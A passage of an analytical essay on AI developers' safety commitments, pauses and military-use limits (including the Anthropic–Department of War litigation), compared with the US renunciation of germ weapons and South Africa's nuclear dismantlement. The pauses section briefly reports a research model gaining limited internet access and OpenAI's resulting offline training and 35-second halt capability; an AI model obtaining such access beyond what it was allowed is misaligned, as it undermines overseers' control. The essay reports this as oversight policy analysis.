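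This promise follows from the worse-actor argument, since a developer that builds AI only to keep it from someone worse has no reason to race against someone equally careful. It also supplies the end condition missing from the founders' early emails about Google. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is. Anthropic describes itself as focused on safety, and its critic David Karpf thought in autumn 2026 that it was winning the AI race, yet OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic isn't close enough to AGI, or isn't the kind of project it had in mind, and nobody outside the company could prove it wrong.

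OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also let the company lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

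These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's of 2024, which required only that a rival be about to cross a threshold. The promise to stay more careful than the rival sets a minimum standard, but that standard falls if the rival becomes more careless. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may be changed or removed.

Google DeepMind took a position much like that of Anthropic's 2026 policy in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It described these as recommendations for the industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Williams and Freund's worry about imitation therefore came rather late. By spring 2025 all three companies had published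 conditions under which they could relax their safeguards depending on what their rivals did, and each could cite the other two as examples.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Later in 2026, two of these companies slowed down though no rule required it. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When it resumed, it trained its frontier models without a live internet connection. It can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

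On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. It might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

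According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. It promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei had proposed that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

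The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group's response to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), calls his essay a step in the right direction but "not far enough". The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so the group thinks slowing down for that long would probably require an international agreement.

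The 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by about four months. These delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but both delays are much shorter than that.

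Other critics were harsher. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85.

All these figures come from models of a process nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. A short delay that hardly affects when superintelligence arrives can still be useful if it gives the company time to finish particular security work.

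The delay is also relevant to Anthropic's argument in February, when it defended dropping its commitment to pause by saying that a developer that stopped alone could lose ground to less careful ones. In November it held back its next model on its own, and Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause, and they may have liked this delay because it was short. Still, the rise suggests that Anthropic could have promised at least brief pauses without waiting for its rivals. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause after a failed test until its safeguards were finished. In November, its leaders decided when to start the delay, and they will also decide when they have made enough progress to end it.

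## AI developers' limits on military use

No customer tried to stop Anthropic from delaying the training of its next model in November 2026. Limits on military use are harder to keep, because the customer that wants them removed is a government, which can punish a company as well as stop buying from it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each started with rules against some or all military uses of their AI, and each had loosened those rules by January 2026. Anthropic then refused to loosen its rules further, and the US government tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with it.

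### Google's pledge against weapons

Google made its pledge under pressure from its employees. It had been helping the Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and in the spring of 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed what the company would not build, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. He added that Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

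Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders reportedly insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

Their reason justifies only part of the change. If democracies need the best AI to defend themselves, their armed forces should be able to buy it, perhaps even for weapons. But Google also dropped its promise not to build surveillance that violates international norms. Democratic leadership is supposed to be preferable because democracies respect people's rights, so keeping that promise would have fitted the new reason well.

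### OpenAI gives its reason afterwards

OpenAI's usage policy explicitly prohibited military use until 10 January 2024, when the company removed the ban. The news site *The Intercept* reported the change two days later. OpenAI said it had wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply. It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure widely used software.

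OpenAI made a similar argument to Google's in October 2024, writing that democracies should continue to lead in AI. In December it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on systems that defend against drones. In June 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million for "warfighting" as well as administrative work.

OpenAI first offered a protective reason for military work nine months after the ban ended. Its earlier reason was sensible but didn't require removing the whole ban, because an exception for cybersecurity would have let OpenAI work with DARPA. Stopping drones that attack soldiers is clearly defensive, but "warfighting" is a much broader term.

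### Anthropic moves into defence

In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence. That November it began supplying Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, a defence software company. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order also has the fullest dated account of what followed.

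By January 2026 Anthropic's rules for the department also allowed offensive cyber operations. The company still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) justified the military work as a whole by the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and "to defeat our autocratic adversaries".

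| Company and date | Old limit | New limit | Reason given | Was it that democracies must lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No weapons development; no "military and warfare" use | Customers may not "develop or use weapons" or injure people | Simpler rules; some security work fits the mission | Only from October 2024 |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, or technology whose "principal purpose" is to injure people; no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Human oversight, and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Global competition over AI | Yes |
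| Anthropic, June 2024 to January 2026 | Foreign intelligence analysis only; no weapons design or malicious cyber operations | Most military uses, except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Defending democracies against autocracies | Yes |

### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was negotiating with Anthropic over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Officials told the company to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts.

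Amodei defended the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made relations worse. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of a later ruling, cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to Claude's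 use in the operation.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but demanded that the company allow all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential.

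Anthropic refused on 26 February. According to Fortune (2026), the company said the department's latest contract wording "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

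Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### How rival developers responded

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns. Common Dreams reported before the deadline that Musk's xAI had signed an agreement and that Google was close to one. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Altman said the deal also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

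Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google signed, in their personal capacities, a court brief supporting the company, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a military system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one, and concluded that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing the department.

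Lin also found that the department kept changing its explanation. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. But Anthropic can't reach a model once the department has installed it, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk in future versions. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" an update. Lin treated this as evidence of pretext. The department had presented the designation as protection against sabotage while it was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic.

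In Washington, a federal appeals court reached the opposite result under a broader law. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, and on 25 September it ruled two to one for the department. As Bot Mutiny summarizes the opinion, this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as the user wants. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and the department needs new versions. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

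Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao had called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But every developer's models are black boxes, and the department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others.

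Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

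As of the start of December 2026, the department can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, including Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic and several agencies' orders to stop using Claude. Appeals could continue for years.

The government has also kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed cooperating on Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was already deploying it.

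### Who should decide which uses are lawful?

The department's main argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can investigate a defense secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. He agrees that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. If a supplier can prohibit lawful uses, it gains some control over defense policy, and the next supplier might object to something much more popular, such as helping an ally under attack.

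Officers also need to know that their tools will work. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two bans. A commander under fire can hardly wait for a vendor's decision. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

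The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes. If so, the two sides were arguing about who had the authority to decide how Claude could be used, not about any planned use. It was reasonable for the department to object in principle to a company's veto, and for Anthropic to ask why the department would not put its intentions into the contract.

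This is a strong case for letting the department choose another supplier, but a much weaker one for punishing a company that says openly what it won't sell. Companies routinely decline government work or attach conditions to it. Lin agreed that the department was free to switch suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

The "lawful" limit can also shift, because the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive that the department can rewrite. The National Security Council rewrote the retaliation-only rule for gas in much the same way in 1956. The argument from democracy therefore supports a law passed by Congress better than it supports leaving the decision to the defense secretary alone. A law that clearly authorized or banned the two uses would address much of what each side complains about.

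### Whether the protective reason still fits

All three companies allowed more military uses than before, but that alone does not show that their defensive justifications no longer apply. Analysing intelligence about a hostile autocracy fits Amodei's justification well. Offensive cyber operations can also fit if the target is an adversary's weapons program. Mass surveillance of Americans does not fit, because it would make a democracy more like the states it is defending itself against. Anthropic's ban on such surveillance therefore follows from its justification and is not a separate limit.

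The argument for keeping powerful AI from autocracies is harder to apply to the capture of Maduro. Venezuela's government was authoritarian, but it had no comparable AI, and nobody feared that it would lead the world in the technology. The argument had nevertheless expanded to cover the raid, and Anthropic did not object. A company that sells to armed forces under a general permission also lets them decide whom to use its products against.

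Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare is probably temporary. The company based it mainly on doubts about Claude's reliability, and Amodei wrote in the same February statement that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The ban would presumably lapse once the models were reliable enough, but Amodei did not say how reliable they would have to be or who would test them.

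### The power to refuse

Google can still turn down a weapons contract, but it no longer has a published rule that employees could cite against one. According to Altman, OpenAI kept some limits in its contract with a customer that had just punished a competitor for insisting on its own. Anthropic has so far kept its power to refuse, but it told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

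Anthropic's refusal has done little to limit the department, which has other suppliers. The company could have given in, using the excuse offered to Williams's chemist George that the work would go on without him. It has succeeded if it only wanted to avoid doing these things itself, but preventing them would require other developers to refuse as well, or a law.

Even while the department accepted Anthropic's limits, the company could not check whether the department followed them. According to Lin's order, the limits existed only in contracts, and Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude. The tear gas rule in Vietnam was at least easy to check, but Anthropic's limits depend on the purpose Claude is used for, which only the customer knows.

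In the month that Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand, it also dropped its promise to pause training, because it did not want to pause alone. Yet it was willing to hold back on military use while rivals were signing contracts. The most likely explanation is that refusing the demand was less risky than pausing. Losing the department as a customer would be expensive, but Anthropic had many others and could go on building frontier models, whereas a long pause in training might have lost it its place among the leading developers. A developer that depended on the military for most of its income would have found it much harder to refuse.

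## Two weapons programs that governments ended

The United States in 1969 and South Africa around 1990 gave up whole weapons programs when they already had finished weapons in storage. A company that refuses some military uses of its AI gives up less, because it can keep building the AI. South Africa's president said that the threat that had justified its nuclear bombs had receded. A change in the threat can't explain the American decision, because the United States ended its germ weapons program while its generals still argued that it had to match the Soviet Union.

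### A scandal about gas reaches the germ program

The controversy that ended the American biological weapons program began mostly over chemical weapons. In March 1968, nerve gas from an Army test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah killed thousands of sheep. The next spring, the Army planned to send about 809 railway cars of obsolete poison gas across the country and dump it in the Atlantic. Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare* reported that critics in Congress halted the shipment after a public outcry. American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and thousands of scientists had already petitioned President Johnson to review the government's chemical and biological programs.

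The Senate Armed Services Committee then voted in the summer of 1969 to cut the entire $16 million for offensive chemical and biological research, as Wright recounts. In August, senators added limits on open-air tests of lethal agents and told the defense secretary to report twice a year on spending.

Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, had expected the criticism. On 30 April he asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate review, which Kissinger ordered on 28 May. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) summarizes the declassified papers from the review. In October, when the biological weapons program was more than 25 years old, the National Security Council staff concluded that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" from which to work out what programs it should have.

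The Army ran the program but was not part of the interdepartmental group that wrote the main study. Laird also closely controlled his own department's contribution. He told officials to consult him as they drafted their papers, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of the review's documents. On one memo he added by hand that he had requested the study and was "most interested in it".

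The President's science advisers had meanwhile concluded that germ weapons had little military value. They recommended that the United States renounce offensive germ warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, passed their advice on to Kissinger on 22 October and urged him to give any such decision wide publicity, because the government's inconsistency had left a "large reservoir of skepticism". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, had sent him papers making a similar case.

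By mid-November Laird wanted to keep only defensive research and enough work to guard against technological surprise. State Department officials advised their secretary to support him. This left the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep an offensive program, almost alone when the Council met on 18 November. The Council heard their case, but the people whose jobs depended on the program did not write the options.

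On 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons of every kind, including the incapacitating ones that had greatly interested Eisenhower's advisers. He also saw a political opportunity. Wampler reports that the next day Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this.

### The toxin gap

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins, the poisons that bacteria, shellfish, snakes and other living things produce. A toxin can't multiply or spread from one person to another, so it resembles a chemical weapon, but the Army made its toxins by growing bacteria. Some scientists at Fort Detrick, the Army's germ weapons laboratory, rewrote their research proposals around toxins, which let them continue much of their old work without breaking the new policy.

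The toxin program was small. In December Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff listed 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin that makes people temporarily ill. The Joint Chiefs thought only the second was worth more research. Guhin recommended treating toxins as chemicals. DuBridge agreed, reasoning that germs are especially dangerous because they can reproduce, which toxins cannot do. The biology was sound, but treating toxins as chemicals would have let officials keep them for retaliation, as the new policy allowed for gas.

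Members of Congress noticed the omission, and on 31 December Kissinger ordered a second review. The Defense Department admitted that it could make toxins only by biological methods and wanted to research chemical methods. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of stockpiling toxins made either way. Nixon rejected both positions in February 1970, less than three months after the original omission. He gave up toxin weapons regardless of how they were made and kept only defensive research.

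The gap for toxins probably closed so fast because the first announcement had been so public. A government that had just taken credit for giving up germ weapons would have looked foolish growing bacteria to make botulinum toxin for cartridges.

### Destroying the stocks

In January 1970 the Army told Fort Detrick's six laboratories to list all their biological agents and munitions, and later told them to include toxins. In July Laird sent Nixon his plan for the stocks, which included 220 pounds of anthrax. He proposed halving the research budget of about $20 million a year and transferring the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff production plant to the health department. Destroying the stocks took about three years.

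Fort Detrick became a centre for cancer research. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) celebrates this conversion but wrongly claims that Nixon stopped all research. Defensive work continued, including the study of offensive aspects that his secret memorandum allowed. The Army moved its research on germs and toxins to its medical command, and the Agriculture Department took over research on crop diseases. Wright thinks these moves separated the study of germs from the chemical weapons program and so made it harder to turn laboratory results directly into munitions.

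### Eleven grams in a storeroom

In May 1975 the CIA found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used storeroom. Frank Church's Senate committee, which was investigating the intelligence agencies, held hearings on the discovery that September. In the committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), Church cites testimony that this much toxin could kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it.

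The CIA had worked with a special division at Fort Detrick since 1952, and the division kept a stock of poisons for the agency. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to the project. In February 1970 Nathan Gordon, a branch chief, had the toxin moved to a CIA building, and he and the project officer told none of their superiors. Gordon later said that destroying the toxin made no sense because it was so hard and expensive to isolate.

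Richard Helms, the director in 1970, and his deputy for covert operations remembered giving clear instructions to destroy the stock. Gordon told the Church Committee that nobody had ever told him about an order from either man. Senator Walter Mondale saw no evidence that the agency had issued a formal one. The storeroom also held other poisons, and according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, officers considered them exempt from the President's order because they were not general weapons of war.

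Wampler writes that the CIA also kept anthrax and smallpox. William Colby, the agency's director in 1975, testified that, according to Defense Department records, Fort Detrick's staff had destroyed everything except the toxin and the venom, though he had no item-by-item account. If he was right, the violation was small compared with the arsenal that the Army destroyed. But the agency still had a poison suited to assassination, which the President had ordered it to give up, and a gun for firing poisoned darts.

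Neither the 1970 inventory nor the yearly reviews that Nixon had ordered revealed the toxin's new location. Colby had repeatedly told staff to report questionable past activities, and in April 1975 a CIA officer outside the project mentioned the Fort Detrick connection, which led to the search. Colby said the controls "seem to have existed but not to have been applied". Wampler thinks such revelations helped persuade Soviet officials that the United States had never given up germ weapons.

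### Why the germ program was easy to give up

Wright calls Nixon's precise reasons obscure, and several explanations fit the record. The usual explanation, as for Britain, is that nuclear weapons had made germ weapons redundant.

*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the US biological weapons program, notes that Nixon ended the program just when it had finally succeeded technically, after 25 years. Mauroni argues that gas and germs weren't redundant, because they offered a step between conventional and nuclear war and helped outnumbered forces. His argument is stronger for gas, which affects soldiers within minutes, because a germ that takes days to make people ill is of little use to a commander under attack.

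Fear that cheap weapons would spread may have mattered more. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department official, argued in October 1969 that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would weaken the United States, because poorer countries could then threaten mass destruction without paying for nuclear weapons. Wright thinks this may have been decisive. A weapon that is nearly useless to a superpower can be very useful to a small state, so the United States had an interest in getting every country to renounce such weapons. Giving up its own first made it easier to ask others to do the same, and the 1972 convention followed.

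Ending the germ weapons program also protected the chemical weapons program. The National Security Council memorandum that ended the germ program required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer to two separate programs. The government kept its chemical stockpile for deterrence and retaliation, and the military kept tear gas and herbicides for use in Vietnam. Wright sees the decision partly as a compromise with critics, in which the government gave up the weapons it needed least.

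The chemical program is a useful comparison because the same officials reviewed it in the same months, and most of the scandals had been about gas. If public anger had decided the matter, the chemical program should have ended first. Instead, the government kept chemical weapons, which more people in the armed forces wanted. This suggests that a program that works well and has many users is hard to end.

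By Wright's account, the United States made no chemical weapons from 1969 until December 1987, under a moratorium it never formally declared. President George H. W. Bush later cancelled the offensive program because he expected a treaty that would bind other countries too. The government was willing to stop producing a useful weapon unilaterally, but it gave up its existing stock only when it expected others to do the same. Frontier AI has far more users than mustard gas had, and reciprocal arrangements seem a more realistic model for it than Nixon's unilateral renunciation.

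### South Africa's bomb, from mining to deterrence

South Africa's nuclear explosives program began with a civilian justification, not a defensive one. Stumpf (1995), an official of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation who later chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, traces the program to the mining industry. The United States was then studying nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and in 1971 South Africa's minister of mines approved a preliminary study of the same idea. After a favourable report in 1974, the head of government approved the top-secret development of an explosive and a test site.

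In August 1977 the superpowers discovered the test site in the Kalahari desert, apparently by satellite, and South Africa abandoned it under diplomatic pressure. The program's official purpose changed to deterrence around this time. Portugal had left Angola and Mozambique, Cuban troops were arriving in Angola, and other countries were refusing to sell South Africa arms. Stumpf also blames the United States for cutting off reactor fuel that South Africa had already paid for. He thinks the United States lost what little influence it had over the program by doing so.

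Sources disagree about when the weapons program began. President de Klerk later said that the government had decided on a deterrent as early as 1974. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* quotes an American intelligence report that puts the start in 1973. If either date is right, the peaceful purpose was already a cover story when the test site was approved. By Stumpf's dates, the program moved from a civilian purpose to a defensive one as the country became more isolated. Both accounts come from people who had worked for the government or from redacted intelligence reports, and neither establishes what ministers privately wanted in 1974.

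In April 1978 the head of government approved a strategy with three phases:

1. South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb.
2. If its territory came under threat, it might secretly tell the United States or other powers.
3. If they still did not help, it might announce the bomb or test one underground.

The strategy was aimed at Washington as much as at the Cubans, since a Western government that learned of the bomb might intervene to keep South Africa from using it. The strategy never got past its first phase. Stumpf says nobody planned to use the bombs in battle, because everyone recognized that using them would bring massive retaliation.

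The limits also held, unlike those on American chemical and biological weapons. In September 1985 the head of government reviewed the program and confirmed a ceiling of seven simple bombs, with only limited, mostly theoretical work on advanced designs. Engineers finished six, and the whole program cost about $200 million. The ceiling may have held because the program was small, one man controlled it directly, and no general was asking for more uses for it.

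### Dismantling the bombs in secret

In December 1988, Cuba agreed to withdraw its 50,000 troops from Angola, under an agreement that also provided for Namibia's independence. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered a study of how to dismantle the bombs and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He approved the plan in principle in November. The plant that enriched uranium for the bombs closed on 1 February 1990, and he issued his written order on 26 February.

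Stumpf's committee consisted of officials from the Atomic Energy Corporation, the arms company Armscor and the defence force, which had made and managed the bombs. The committee began taking the first bomb apart in July. De Klerk appointed a retired physics professor, W. L. Mouton, to check that the committee had accounted for every gram of nuclear material and destroyed all the hardware and design information.

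South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991 but kept its former bombs secret. The treaty did not require it to disclose weapons it no longer had. South African History Online says the government hoped never to admit to the program. The African National Congress (ANC), which expected to win the coming elections, pressed the government for the truth, and foreign governments suspected that South Africa was hiding uranium.

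On 24 March 1993, De Klerk gave in and told parliament about the six bombs (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, 1993). In the speech, he offered international inspectors full access to the sites and records. He also complained that the allegations were starting to resemble a campaign and were harming the country's nuclear exports.

The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members of the treaty keep nuclear material out of weapons. Their hardest job was working out how much bomb-grade uranium the plant could have made. They compared its operating records with the uranium that had gone in and come out, including more than 270 cylinders of leftover material that nobody had measured precisely. In September 1993 the IAEA found it reasonable to conclude that the amount South Africa had declared was consistent with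 what the plant could have made.

Outsiders had worried that some of South Africa's enriched uranium was unaccounted for. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* reported an American expert's estimate that six bombs needed 150 kilograms, leaving another 250 unexplained. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an enthusiast's site, says that inspectors had found about 400 kilograms in storage, which is the sum of the two. The extra uranium was probably never missing, because South Africa had made more than it put into bombs.

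### Did the threat recede, or was the government about to change?

De Klerk said the Angolan ceasefire, the Cuban withdrawal and the end of the Cold War had made a deterrent "not only superfluous, but in fact an obstacle" to better foreign relations. Joining the treaty would also bring trade in nuclear technology. The other view is that the white minority government did not want to leave atomic bombs to a black majority government led by the ANC.

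De Klerk's reason fits the dates fairly well. The threat he cited had been real enough, with Cuban troops fighting near the border, and it faded within about a year. He made his decision in the autumn that the Berlin Wall fell. But his predecessor, P. W. Botha, had kept the program running for months after the Cubans agreed to withdraw, so it ended only after a new president took office, even though the threat was already fading.

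The dates also fit the other view. The enrichment plant closed the day before de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and opened the way to majority rule. South African History Online reports that the government destroyed about 12,000 documents, which people later described as an attempt to stop any successor from rebuilding the weapons. If the government had thought only that the danger had passed, it might have kept the designs in case the danger returned.

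This is suggestive but not proof, because burning the designs also kept them from thieves and foreign buyers and made the decision more convincing abroad. The most plausible explanation is that the changed threat made the bombs unnecessary, while the coming change of government made it urgent to get rid of them before anyone else could decide what to do with them. The lost papers might have shown which mattered more.

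The ANC questioned even the original justification, calling the bombs part of a conspiracy "to deter democracy and preserve apartheid at all costs". Stumpf himself concedes that South Africa was isolated mainly because of its racial policies. The government could therefore reduce the threat by changing its own conduct, an option that people rarely mention when they justify a weapons program as protection.

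### What the two endings had in common

Nixon and de Klerk each ended a program that he had not started. Nixon was in his first year as president and de Klerk in his first months. Each could close the program without admitting that he had been wrong to open it, and could present the decision as a break with his predecessor. De Klerk had known about the bombs as a minister, but Vorster and Botha were responsible for the program. New leaders do not always end the weapons programs they inherit, since Truman inherited the atomic bomb and used it.

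Neither leader faced many opponents. Nixon overruled the Joint Chiefs, who had other weapons to protect. Secrecy had shielded South Africa's program from critics, but it also meant that few people knew enough to defend the program. A secret program may be easier for a leader to end than a public one with factories in many districts, though secrecy also makes it less likely that anyone will ask the leader to end it.

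The two governments differed in how they used the program's own staff. In the United States, the Army stayed out of the main group while officials decided whether to continue. In South Africa, the people who had built the bombs dismantled them, but only after the president had set that goal, and an outside auditor watched the work. A government can keep staff out of the decision and still have them do the dismantling, because the people who built a weapon know best how to take it apart but also have the most to lose from the decision to do so.

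Both countries had other uses for the programs' staff and buildings. Fort Detrick was converted to cancer research, and de Klerk planned to use the bombs' uranium to make medical isotopes. Destroying the weapons also made the decisions harder to reverse. A government can change a policy quickly, as the United States did when it dropped its retaliation-only rule in 1956, but a successor to de Klerk who wanted the bombs back would have had to rebuild them without the drawings.

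Checking worked much better for uranium than for toxin. The IAEA could compare what went into the enrichment plant with what came out, even years later and with imperfect records. Nobody could do that for a few grams of toxin, which fitted in small medical bottles and left no comparable trail, and the CIA found its own stock because an officer spoke up.

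## Treaty limits and inspections that test a defensive purpose

Germs and poison gas are harder to track than the uranium in South Africa's bombs. The treaties that ban them as weapons still let members keep some for defence, under a purpose test that permits or forbids a material according to its intended use. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, each government applies this test to itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits amounts, and inspectors check that members comply with those limits.

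### What the Biological Weapons Convention leaves out

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention lets members keep germs and toxins only if protection or another peaceful purpose justifies both the kind and the amount. It forbids all weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such germs or toxins for hostile purposes. It sets no numerical limit on the amount members may keep.

The article does not mention research either. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, Leitenberg traces the omission to the negotiations. In an early paper, Britain proposed opening suspicious research to civilian health authorities and, if necessary, international investigators. Its later draft of July 1969 would have banned "research aimed at production" of the forbidden agents. The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text dropped the word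 "research". A laboratory can therefore study almost anything until its work becomes "development", and governments have never agreed on when that happens.

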